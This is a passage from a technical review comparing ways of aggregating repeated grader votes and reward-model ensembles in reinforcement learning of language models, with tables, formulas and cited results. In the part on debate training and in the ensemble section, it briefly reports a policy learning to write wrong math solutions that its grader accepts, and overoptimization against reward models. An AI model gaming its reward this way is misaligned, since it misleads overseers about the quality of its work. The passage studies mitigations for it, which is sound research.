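| 3 | 1 | +0.30 | +1.00 | −0.38 | +0.15 |
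| 2 | 1 | −0.30 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.93 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.51 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −1.29 |

Hard majority encourages the response with three passes as strongly as the one with five. The minimum discourages a response with four passes as much as one with none. Hard majority gives equal rewards to both responses in 12 of the group's 28 pairs, compared with 21 for the minimum and 2 for the mean.

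Hard majority is also the rule most sensitive to a vote near its threshold. If the response with three passes loses one, its advantage falls from +1.00 to −0.77 under hard majority but only from +0.30 to −0.23 under the mean. That vote has no effect under the minimum. But if the top response loses one of its five passes, every response gets a reward of 0 under the minimum, so the group stops contributing to training.

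The rules are therefore sensitive to noise in different groups. The mean and the minimum amplify a stray fail when every other verdict in the group is a pass, and hard majority amplifies a stray vote when the verdicts on a response are almost evenly split.

### How often a group gives no gradient

For hard rewards, the chance of a uniform group has a simple formula. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent and give its probability as:

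p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the chance that a response to the prompt earns a reward of 1. They applied it to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of problems would give no gradient on an average draw, and with groups of 64 the figure was still 17%. The model had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and at those success rates larger groups can't help.

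With repeated votes, p depends on the aggregation rule. The table gives the chance that all eight responses receive the same reward, assuming five independent votes on one criterion. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 has the same figures as the mean because it never assigns the same reward to two responses with different vote counts.

| Pass probabilities in the group | Mean | Hard majority | Minimum |
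|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.2 | 0.1% | 62% | 99.7% |
| All 0.5 | below 0.1% | 0.8% | 78% |
| All 0.8 | 0.1% | 62% | 4% |
| All 0.95 | 13% | 99% | 13% |
| Four 0.4, four 0.2 | below 0.1% | 17% | 96% |
| Four 0.9, four 0.7 | below 0.1% | 47% | 1% |

In the top four rows, the grader has no preference among the responses, so any gradient comes from vote noise. A high rate of uniform groups is good in these rows, and hard majority does best when q is 0.8 or 0.95. In the bottom two rows, half of the responses are better than the other half. Hard majority wastes nearly half of the groups when the two halves have q = 0.9 and q = 0.7, and the minimum wastes almost all of them when the halves have q = 0.4 and q = 0.2.

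Compared with hard rewards, graded rewards produce a gradient in more groups whose responses really differ, but also in groups whose rewards differ only because of noise. Normalization gives both kinds of group the same weight, so the share of groups with a gradient is a poor measure of how much the policy can learn from them.

Rubrics with many criteria make uniform groups rarer under every aggregation rule, since all the responses in a group would need the same total score. But as the policy masters more of the criteria, fewer of them separate the responses, and a lost vote on a mastered criterion can again become the only difference in the group.

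### Changing the normalization

A trainer who wants graded rewards without the amplification can change the training algorithm instead of the aggregation rule. The simplest change is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO.

Bay and Yearick's main result is that, for hard rewards, GRPO's update on one prompt is the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a direction that makes passing responses more likely and failing ones less likely. The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out GRPO's limits on large changes. In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.50 when four responses pass and 0.33 when seven do. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the multiplier would be the variance, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

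*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the division as inflating the advantages of groups split seven to one. By Bay and Yearick's formula, such a group still moves the policy less than an evenly split one, but the division raises its influence from 44% to 66% of the evenly split group's.

Removing the division changes the result much more for graded rewards. With the division, the group with one lost vote has the same advantages as a hard seven-to-one split, so its multiplier is also 0.33. Without the division, the multiplier is 0.02 because the two rewards differ by only 0.2. The lost vote then has about 9% of the influence of an even split between full passes and complete fails, instead of 66%. The minimum benefits less because it gives the eighth response a reward of 0, so its multiplier without the division is 0.11.

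*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* tested removing the division on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the unbounded scores of a reward model as the reward. The trained model's win rate rose from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts from Arena-Hard. In mathematics, where an exact checker gave rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference. This fits the paper's account of noise, since an exact checker produces none. But the experiment didn't measure the noise in the reward model's scores, so it supports this explanation without ruling out others.

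Other evidence favours keeping the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits it with lowering the variance of the gradient and making training more stable. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 problems and an exact checker, GRPO reached a success rate of 0.99 on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. The simulated policy had only one parameter per problem, so the result illustrates the mechanism more than it predicts what a language model would do.

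The division also doesn't correct for small groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that correct responses to difficult prompts receive too small an advantage on average, even after normalization. Taking the minimum of the votes makes this likely. If every response has q = 0.5, the chance that all five votes pass a response is 1 in 32. A response that passes would have an advantage of 5.6 measured against the policy's full range of responses, but in a group of eight its advantage can't exceed 2.65.

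Another common change is to skip groups whose responses all get the same reward and sample replacements, as a method called DAPO does. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO was the fastest of the three methods on the hardest problems but required 3.5 times as much sampling. With an exact checker, every group the filter keeps contains both right and wrong answers. With noisy votes and a graded reward, the filter also keeps groups whose rewards differ only because of one mistaken vote. For eight correct responses with q = 0.98, it would discard the 45% of groups in which all forty votes are passes and train only on groups with at least one mistaken fail.

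Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, directly compare hard and graded rewards under the division. They train models to recommend films, books and music in response to Reddit requests that several people have answered with different titles. Each person's answer counts as a vote for every title it names. A recommended title earns either a graded reward equal to the fraction of people who named it, or a hard reward of 1 if anyone did, which is more lenient than requiring a majority.

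Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales hard rewards (0 or 1) almost evenly. In a group of eight with unequal hard rewards, the standard deviation must lie between 0.33 and 0.50, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. When the reward is the fraction of votes, the division can amplify a single vote by as much as the number of voters. For example, a title named by one person in forty can earn the same advantage as a title named by all forty. With five grader votes, the standard deviation in a group of eight can be as low as 0.066, so the scaling can vary by a factor of 7.6.

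The experiments were less clear. A Llama-3.2-3B run with the averaged reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally with the same reward once Li and colleagues controlled the length of the recommendation lists. They describe the proof as a worst case. Scaling by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group also kept training with the averaged reward stable, but scaling by group gave better results for both rewards on their 2-billion-parameter model.

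They also tried normalizing before averaging, computing a separate set of advantages from each person's answer and then averaging the advantages. With grader votes, the first vote on every response would form one set of rewards, the second vote another, and so on. In the group with one lost vote, four of the five sets would be uniform and the fifth would give the eighth response −2.65, so its averaged advantage would be −0.53, a fifth as large. In the recommendation task, averaging the advantages improved recall, the share of people's suggestions that the model's list contained, by 0.93 percentage points over using one person's answer at a time.

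### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Without the division, the size of the differences between rewards matters again. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how the size of these differences affects training speed, measuring it as the variance of the reward across the responses the policy is likely to write. This differs from the vote variance, which describes repeated verdicts on one response.

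The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount provably grows at least in proportion to the reward's variance to the power −1/3. Training is therefore slow when the reward gives likely responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them perfectly. The proof assumes exact gradients, and the bound leaves out factors such as the length of the responses.

Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with several reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. They constructed one reward that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences, so its variance was only 0.11. Training with it raised the ground-truth reward more slowly than training with a reward model that had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. Across the rewards tested, improvement after one epoch correlated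 at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, because the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and could decline.

These runs used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Under GRPO, which does divide by it, compressing all the rewards for a prompt by the same factor would change nothing. The result therefore applies most directly to trainers who have removed the division.

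For them, the aggregation rule can change training speed considerably. Take a group in which half of the responses have q = 0.4 and half have q = 0.2, with five votes each. The variance of the expected rewards is 0.010 under the mean, 0.017 under hard majority and 0.00002 under the minimum. If all prompts were like this one, the lower bound on training time would be about seven times as high under the minimum as under the mean. With q = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the order reverses, and the minimum has the highest variance at 0.045, followed by the mean at 0.010 and hard majority at 0.006.

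Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that works well for one policy can be nearly flat for another, and these figures show the same for aggregation rules. Razin and colleagues also suggest that combining several reward models makes a flat reward less likely. With pass/fail votes, this depends on the rule, since requiring unanimity can flatten a reward that would be steep with a single verdict. Reward variance from vote noise doesn't help, because it doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction.

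### Training runs with hard and graded rewards

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared true/false verdicts with 0–10 ratings in GRPO training. The study trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with groups of eight responses. With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of response pairs had the same reward, and 3% to 8% of groups were uniform, meaning all eight responses had the same reward. The ratings reduced ties between pairs, and they also made uniform groups rarer in seven of the eight combinations of policy, grader and subject.

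The ratings gave better test results mostly in runs with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-20B. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they did better in only three of eight comparisons. The largest gain with the stronger grader, on a test of scholarly questions, was from 0.557 to 0.589. Several other differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In a follow-up with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the ratings did better in three of four comparisons.

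The study links the advantage to the finer rewards, but its other results make this uncertain. In one medical setting, having the grader skip its written explanation raised the share of uniform groups from 6% to 39% and the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69%. The trained policy's scores hardly changed, at 0.262 against 0.261 on one test and 0.323 against 0.321 on the other. Evidently, a large rise in ties does not necessarily make the policy worse, although the tie rates come from a single run and skipping the explanation also changed the verdicts themselves. The ratings were also more consistent across repeated calls in seven of eight settings, so the two formats differed in noise as well as in how fine the rewards were.

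The study varied the scale of a single verdict and didn't collect several votes. A rating of 6 can mean that the response partly meets the criterion, whereas three passes out of five mean that the grader is inconsistent about it. Vote fractions also reduce ties, because they too allow more possible reward values, but they may not produce the same gains in test results.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. Its grader decides whether an answer matches an expert's reference answer. The binary reward is the grader's verdict, and the soft reward is the probability the grader assigns to a pass. The mean vote fraction would approach this probability as the number of calls grew. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on exam questions using three algorithms and their own 7-billion-parameter grader.

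| Algorithm | University subjects, binary | University subjects, soft | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.3% | 31.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | 29.1% | 29.0% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 30.0% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The soft reward helped with two of the three algorithms on university subjects and made almost no difference in mathematics. Su and colleagues suggest that the grader is nearly certain about mathematical answers, so the soft and hard rewards are almost the same. Results on university subjects were similar with a much larger grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The soft reward raised scores by 3.7 points under REINFORCE and 2.2 under RLOO, but lowered them by 1.5 under REINFORCE++.

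All of these runs normalized rewards over the whole batch. Small differences within a group of nearly equal soft rewards would therefore have stayed small, whereas GRPO would have scaled them up. The results support graded rewards when the grader is uncertain, but they don't test graded rewards with per-group normalization, the combination that causes trouble when a vote is lost.

Su and colleagues also show that a graded reward can be worse than a hard one if its intermediate values don't track quality. They replaced the grader with a simple program that had two versions. The binary version checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response, and the soft version measured how many words the two had in common. Under REINFORCE, the soft version reduced math accuracy from 57.2% to 41.7%. They suspect that extra words in correct answers lowered the score.

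In Li and colleagues' recommendation task, using all the votes mattered more than the choice between hard and graded rewards. The share of comparisons between lists of films that gave no signal was 55% when the reward came from one randomly chosen person's answer and 12% when it came from everyone's answers. With list lengths controlled, recall differed by only 0.08 percentage points between the averaged reward and the hard one (95% interval −0.45 to +0.29). However, people who recommend different films can all be right, whereas at least one of two conflicting verdicts on the same criterion is usually wrong.

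## Repeated votes from one grader and what the extra calls buy

Repeated calls to one grader can remove only the random variation in its verdicts, so their value depends on how large that variation is and how much the extra calls cost. Patel and colleagues measured this variation for one grader, then trained policies with up to 32 scores per response.

### How much one grader's verdicts vary

The measurement used 1,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback instruction dataset. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Patel and colleagues treated the 16 rounds of scoring as 16 judges and measured their agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W.

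Each round ranks the eight responses. Adding up a response's ranks over all rounds gives its rank total. If the rounds agree, some responses have much higher totals than others, and if the rankings are unrelated, the totals are similar. Without ties, the formula is:

W = 12S / (k²(G³ − G))

where k is the number of rounds, G is the number of responses and S is the sum of squared differences between the rank totals and their mean. W is 1 when every round gives the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median over the 1,000 prompts was 0.614. With 16 rounds, this corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.59 between any two rounds, so roughly 59% of the variance in ranks came from stable differences between responses and 41% from scatter.

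Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9. A low W doesn't prove that a grader is erratic, because even slight scatter reorders responses that are nearly equal in quality. All eight responses came from the same policy, and their average scores depended more on the prompt than on the response. But some of the scatter was large. Repeated scores on a single response had a standard deviation of up to about 4.5 points, which requires scores near both ends of the scale.

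Pass/fail verdicts also vary between runs. *OSReward* (2026), an evaluation of graders for agents that operate computers, reports that running the same grader twice on the same input changed 6–9% of verdicts. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so a grader's benchmark score can hold steady even when its individual rewards change.

Repeating calls can reduce inconsistency more for some graders than for others. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked graders to choose between two responses. They varied the prompt wording and the order of the responses, and repeated each call. Differences between identical calls made up 76% of all disagreement for a Qwen grader and 88% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma-3-27B-IT and Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest source of disagreement was the order of the responses, and repeating calls in the same order does not reduce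 it.

Making the grader deterministic instead makes it more sensitive to wording. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples, from 1 to 0, the variation between the Qwen grader's identical calls dropped from 0.354 to 0.006 on their scale, but the variation due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. At a temperature of 0, a grader that answers without reasoning first always gives a pass under a wording with a pass probability of 0.6 and always gives a fail under one with 0.4, so a small effect of wording can reverse the verdict. Some services don't let users set the temperature at all. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which grades financial models built by AI agents, relied on repeated votes for this reason.

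### Training on the most common of many scores

Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1, 8, 16 or 32 scores per response. The reward was the mode of the scores, which they call majority voting. Their baseline was MaxRL, which divides the difference between each response's reward and the group mean by that mean instead of by the standard deviation.

On AlpacaEval, another model compared each trained policy's answers with those of the untrained policy, so a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement. The MaxRL policy's win rate was 0.532 with one score per response, 0.546 with 16, and slightly lower with 32. Making 16 times as many grader calls therefore raised the win rate by 1.4 percentage points.

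Even that gain is uncertain, because Patel and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of training runs behind each win rate. With 805 prompts in the benchmark, a single win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. Changing the normalization made a larger difference than voting, since ordinary GRPO with one score per response reached 0.569.

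The sweep also provides little evidence about averaging, because the mode can remain noisy however many scores a trainer collects. Suppose a grader scores a response 5 on half of its calls and 9 on the other half. A single score has a variance of 4. The mode of any odd number of scores is still 5 or 9 with equal probability, so its variance is also 4, whereas the mean of 15 scores has a variance of 0.27. The mode becomes reliable only when one score is clearly more probable than the rest.

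### Splitting one score into thresholds

Patel and colleagues' own method, Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization (ODRPO), is meant to limit the damage from a stray score without extra grader calls. It converts a score from 1 to 10 into nine pass/fail results, one for each threshold from 2 to 10. For each threshold, it calculates a separate advantage from the group's passes and fails, then sums these advantages. A threshold contributes nothing if all responses pass it or all fail it.

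Suppose four responses receive scores of 9, 8, 7 and 7. Only two thresholds separate them, "at least 8" and "at least 9". On the first, two responses pass and two fail, so the advantages are +1 and −1. On the second, one passes and three fail, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. Response A, which scored 9, passes both and receives a total of +2.73. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the grader mistakenly gives response D a 2.

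| Response | Score | GRPO | Threshold sum | GRPO, D scored 2 | Threshold sum, D scored 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +1.51 | +2.73 | +0.93 | +5.62 |
| B | 8 | +0.30 | +0.42 | +0.56 | +3.31 |
| C | 7 | −0.90 | −1.58 | +0.19 | +1.31 |
| D | 7 | −0.90 | −1.58 | −1.67 | −10.24 |

Under GRPO, the mistake increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences among the other three responses. The gap between A and C falls from 2.41 to 0.74. In the threshold sum, that gap stays at 4.31 because D fails "at least 8" and "at least 9" with either score.

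The protection is only partial. With D at 2, the five thresholds from 3 to 7 now separate it from the others, and each one raises the advantages of A, B and C. As a result, C gets a positive advantage under both methods, even though it was below average before the mistake.

ODRPO can also weight the thresholds. The Gini scheme gives more weight to thresholds that about half of the group passes. Gini-Median also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median score. In this example, Gini-Median makes C's advantage negative again, but Gini does not. After adding up the thresholds, Patel and colleagues normalize the advantages over the whole training batch.

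With MaxRL's normalization and one score per response, the Gini version reached a win rate of 0.569 and Gini-Median 0.572, both above the best MaxRL result with repeated scores. Gini-Median reached 0.598 with 32 scores, so extra calls may still help after the split. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the Gini-Median version scored lower than the one-score MaxRL policy, at 0.644 against 0.661. These comparisons also lack error bars.

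Patel and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the split. When rewards have three or more levels, the average update under GRPO or MaxRL might not be the gradient of any single objective, but the sum over thresholds is. They acknowledge that Gini-Median weighting and batch normalization both violate the conditions for this result, so it doesn't strictly apply to the policies they trained.

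### Where majority votes stop helping

Peng and colleagues studied vote counts without training a policy. Their benchmark contains 2,458 human-labeled pairs of an output and a criterion, taken from research reports and coding agents' logs. They ran six graders nine times each on a fifth of the benchmark, at a temperature of 1, and compared majority votes with single verdicts.

The table shows how balanced accuracy changes relative to a single vote, in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of a grader's accuracy on satisfied and on unsatisfied criteria.

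| Grader | Reports, 3 votes | Reports, 5 | Reports, 9 | Coding, 3 votes | Coding, 5 | Coding, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
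| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Most of the benefit came from the first few votes, and Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five. Gains were larger on the coding logs, which average 49,000 tokens, than on the reports, which average 7,000. But the coding subset has only about 170 pairs, and the criterion would be unsatisfied in only about 30 of them if the proportion is the same as in the full benchmark. A handful of verdicts can therefore change the result by a few points.

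GPT-OSS-120B became worse on coding as votes were added because hard majority amplifies whichever verdict is more probable. On 20% of the criteria, the model gave the wrong verdict more often than the right one. Single verdicts on these criteria were correct 10.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% for majorities of three, 4.4% for majorities of five and 2.4% for majorities of seven. Majorities of nine were never correct, but only because Peng and colleagues had used the same nine verdicts to sort the criteria into groups.

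The mean vote fraction would have left these errors unchanged, but it would also have lost the correction that hard majority provides on the other 80% of criteria.

These are gains in agreement with human labels on fixed outputs, so they may not carry over to a policy that adapts to the grader.

### Recipes that average repeated calls

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes one of the heaviest uses of repeated grading. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored each response on each checklist item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the recipe averaged the scores. If a program could check an item, the recipe averaged the program's result with the grader's score. It then combined the items in a weighted sum. Unlike GRPO, the training was offline and used a fixed set of response pairs. The policy learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred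 response in each pair more likely.

The same work compares policies trained with 3, 5, 10 and 25 scores per item. Grading took 32, 40, 72 and 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, while training each policy took about three hours. All four policies performed similarly on IFEval and on InFoBench, another test of instruction following. On a third test, FollowBench, gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 scores, especially for requirements about content and situation. Using five scores retained much of the benefit of using 25 and took less than half the grading time.

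These results may not transfer to GRPO. DPO uses the scores only to choose pairs and decide which response is better, so small errors in a score often have no effect. But the recipe keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on at least one checklist item, and noisy scores can create such gaps by chance. Averaging has the extra benefit of reducing these chance gaps, which doesn't apply to ordinary GRPO because it has no such selection step.

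In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, online to solve mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times without seeing the reference answer, and the reward was the mean of the eight verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising, as the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the grader accepted.

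Another set of runs kept the eight votes and also trained the policy to write a critique of each solution, which the grader read before voting. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much longer. Kenton and colleagues didn't vary the number of votes, so their results don't show how much averaging contributed, but eight votes weren't enough to prevent overoptimization.

### More votes or more responses

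A trainer with a fixed budget can use it to collect more votes per response or to score more responses. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. They prove that zero-mean reward noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged and adds variance that falls as the number of responses grows. A trainer can therefore reduce the effect of grading noise by scoring more responses once each. Systematic bias in the reward can distort the gradient, and neither more votes nor more responses will correct it.

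The best number of votes follows from a simple model. Let each response cost c_r to generate and each grader call cost c_j. The reward is the mean vote fraction, a single verdict has variance σ_v² around the response's pass probability, and pass probabilities vary between responses with variance σ_y². For n responses with k votes each:

cost = n(c_r + kc_j)

variance of the average reward = (σ_y² + σ_v²/k)/n

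The variation between responses counts as noise here because it depends on which responses the policy happened to sample. For a budget B, n is B/(c_r + kc_j), and substituting this into the second formula gives:

variance = (σ_y² + σ_v²/k)(c_r + kc_j)/B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k. One, σ_y²c_jk, rises with k, and the other, σ_v²c_r/k, falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

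k = √(σ_v²c_r / σ_y²c_j)

Suppose half of the responses have a pass probability of 0.9 and half have 0.5. The average variance of a verdict, σ_v², is 0.17, and the variance of the pass probability across responses, σ_y², is 0.04. If a response costs four times as much as a grader call, the best number of calls per response, k, is √17, or about 4.1. The table assumes a budget equal to the price of 720 grader calls.

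| Votes per response | Responses | Variance relative to four votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 120 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 60 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 36 | 1.53 |

The exact number of votes per response, k, matters little near the optimum, but 16 votes are almost as inefficient as one. If a grader call costs twice as much as a response, the best k falls to about 1.5, and one vote does nearly as well as two.

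The model uses the variance of the average reward as a proxy for gradient noise. This is reasonable if how strongly a response affects the gradient is unrelated to its reward, and if the average update is small compared with its noise. The model also assumes independent votes and ignores division by the group's standard deviation. It doesn't apply to hard majority or the minimum, because changing k changes their expected reward as well as its variance.

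A second vote is worthwhile only if c_r/c_j exceeds 2σ_y²/σ_v². In Patel and colleagues' measurement, which used ranks as a rough substitute for scores, the variance between votes on the same response (σ_v²) was about 0.7 times the variance between responses (σ_y²). At that ratio, two votes beat one only if a response costs more than about three times as much as a grader call. As responses become more alike during training, σ_y² shrinks and the best k rises. If half of the responses have a pass probability of 0.98 and half have 0.90, the best k is about 12 at the costs used in the table.

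The first call on a response can also take longer than later ones, because later samples can reuse the grader's processing of the response. In the checklist study, going from 3 to 25 scores multiplied the number of scores by more than eight but the grading time by less than three. A straight line between those two points implies a fixed time of 24 hours, with each score adding 2.7 hours, although the intermediate times don't lie on it exactly. The fixed part belongs in c_r because it is incurred once per response. This favours several votes when verdicts are short, but the advantage is much smaller if the grader writes a long chain of reasoning before each verdict.

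Measurements outside training show that repetition can waste calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no grader. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls for additional questions first. About 80% of the variance came from differences between questions, which repeating the same questions could not reduce.

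Trainers can collect a different number of votes for each response. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) shows that dividing calls equally is inefficient when scores vary more for some responses than for others. Its method sends the next call to the response with the highest ratio of score variance to calls already received.

For pass/fail votes, an even simpler way to save calls under hard majority or the minimum is to stop as soon as the outcome is certain. A majority of five is settled once three verdicts agree, which takes 3.6 calls on average at a pass probability of 0.8 and 3.2 at 0.95. The minimum is settled by the first fail, so at a pass probability of 0.2 it takes 1.25 calls on average instead of five. Neither reward changes, but the calls must run one after another. The mean doesn't allow this shortcut. If a trainer takes two votes and adds a third only when they disagree, a response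 with a pass probability of 0.8 gets an average reward of 0.83 instead of 0.8, because the rule gives less weight to split votes.

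## Minimum and disagreement-penalty rules in reward-model ensembles

In 2023, Coste and colleagues introduced the minimum rule and the disagreement penalty to language-model training as ways of combining reward models, borrowing both from older work on optimization and reinforcement learning. Their results are important evidence that strict rules can prevent overoptimization, but separately trained reward models differ from repeated calls to one grader in ways that affect both rules.

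Reward models trained on the same preference data with different random seeds tend to give similar scores to responses like those in the training data and different scores to unusual ones. A policy optimized against one reward model can learn to produce responses that the model overrates. If the other models don't overrate the same responses, using the lowest score or penalizing the spread of scores will reduce the reward.

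### The design of the first experiments

To measure overoptimization, Coste and colleagues followed a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model serves as the ground truth. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which was labeled better. Coste and colleagues then trained much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on these labels. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

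Each ensemble contained five reward models trained with the same settings on the same data, including the same flipped labels. The models differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training examples.

Coste and colleagues optimized against these ensembles in two ways. The first, best-of-n sampling, doesn't train the policy. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the ensemble scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. A larger n means a harder search for high scores, including mistaken ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this search moves the answers from the policy's ordinary output. Coste and colleagues calculate it as:

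KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Eisenstein and colleagues treat the same formula as an upper bound. Its value is 0 for one response and 8.4 for 12,500 responses, the largest number in the experiments.

The second method was PPO, which changes the policy itself. Trainers usually combine PPO with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward for responses that have become more likely than they were before training:

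penalized reward = reward − w × log(p/p₀)

Here p is the response's probability under the current policy, p₀ its probability under the initial policy, and w the KL weight. If a response has become 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is 0.07 at w = 0.01 and 1.4 at w = 0.2. Unlike the disagreement penalty, this penalty doesn't depend on the scores.

### What the strict rules achieved

In best-of-n with clean labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gain reached about 75%. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all produced gains of this size, so most of the benefit came from using five models.

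With flipped labels, the gold score under the mean eventually declined as n grew, which is overoptimization. It did not decline under the minimum or the penalty, even at n = 12,500 responses. The difference between the rules was still small at that point. Answers chosen by the minimum beat those chosen by single reward models 58.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the penalty and 57.8% for the mean.

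Under PPO, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which also limited real improvement. With flipped labels, the mean gave its best final result at a KL weight of 0.1.

The differences between the rules were also clearer with PPO. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and flipped labels, policies trained with the penalty beat those trained on single reward models 63.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the mean. With 7-million-parameter reward models, the figures were 59.0% for the penalty, 57.9% for the minimum and 50.8% for the mean. The standard deviations were between 3 and 4 points, so these results favour the penalty and the minimum over the mean but don't show which of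 the two is better.

With flipped labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5 times during training when PPO maximized their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was moving toward responses that some models scored much higher than others. The penalty lowered the reward for those responses, which may be why it helped.

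Choosing the most accurate reward model would not have prevented overoptimization. In one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Ensembles of four or five models performed similarly, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

Using a gold model as the ground truth may have made the minimum and disagreement-penalty rules look better than they would with human data. The reward models learned from the gold model's preferences, so their errors came from their limited size, limited training data and randomly flipped labels. Human preference data can also contain consistent biases, which every reward model in the ensemble may learn.

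### Ensembles that share pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to test whether different seeds make reward models different enough to be useful in an ensemble. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. A finetune ensemble combines five reward models that started from the same pretrained model, while a pretrain ensemble combines five that started from different ones.

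Reward models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but they often preferred different outputs. When two 3-billion-parameter reward models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and 40% of the time if they weren't. Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore share many preferences.

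The table gives best-of-n results for the pretrain ensembles. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the initial policy. The policy generated 64 responses per prompt for summaries and 32 for dialogue. The last column gives results for the rule that subtracts one standard deviation from the ensemble's mean reward.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus deviation |
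|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
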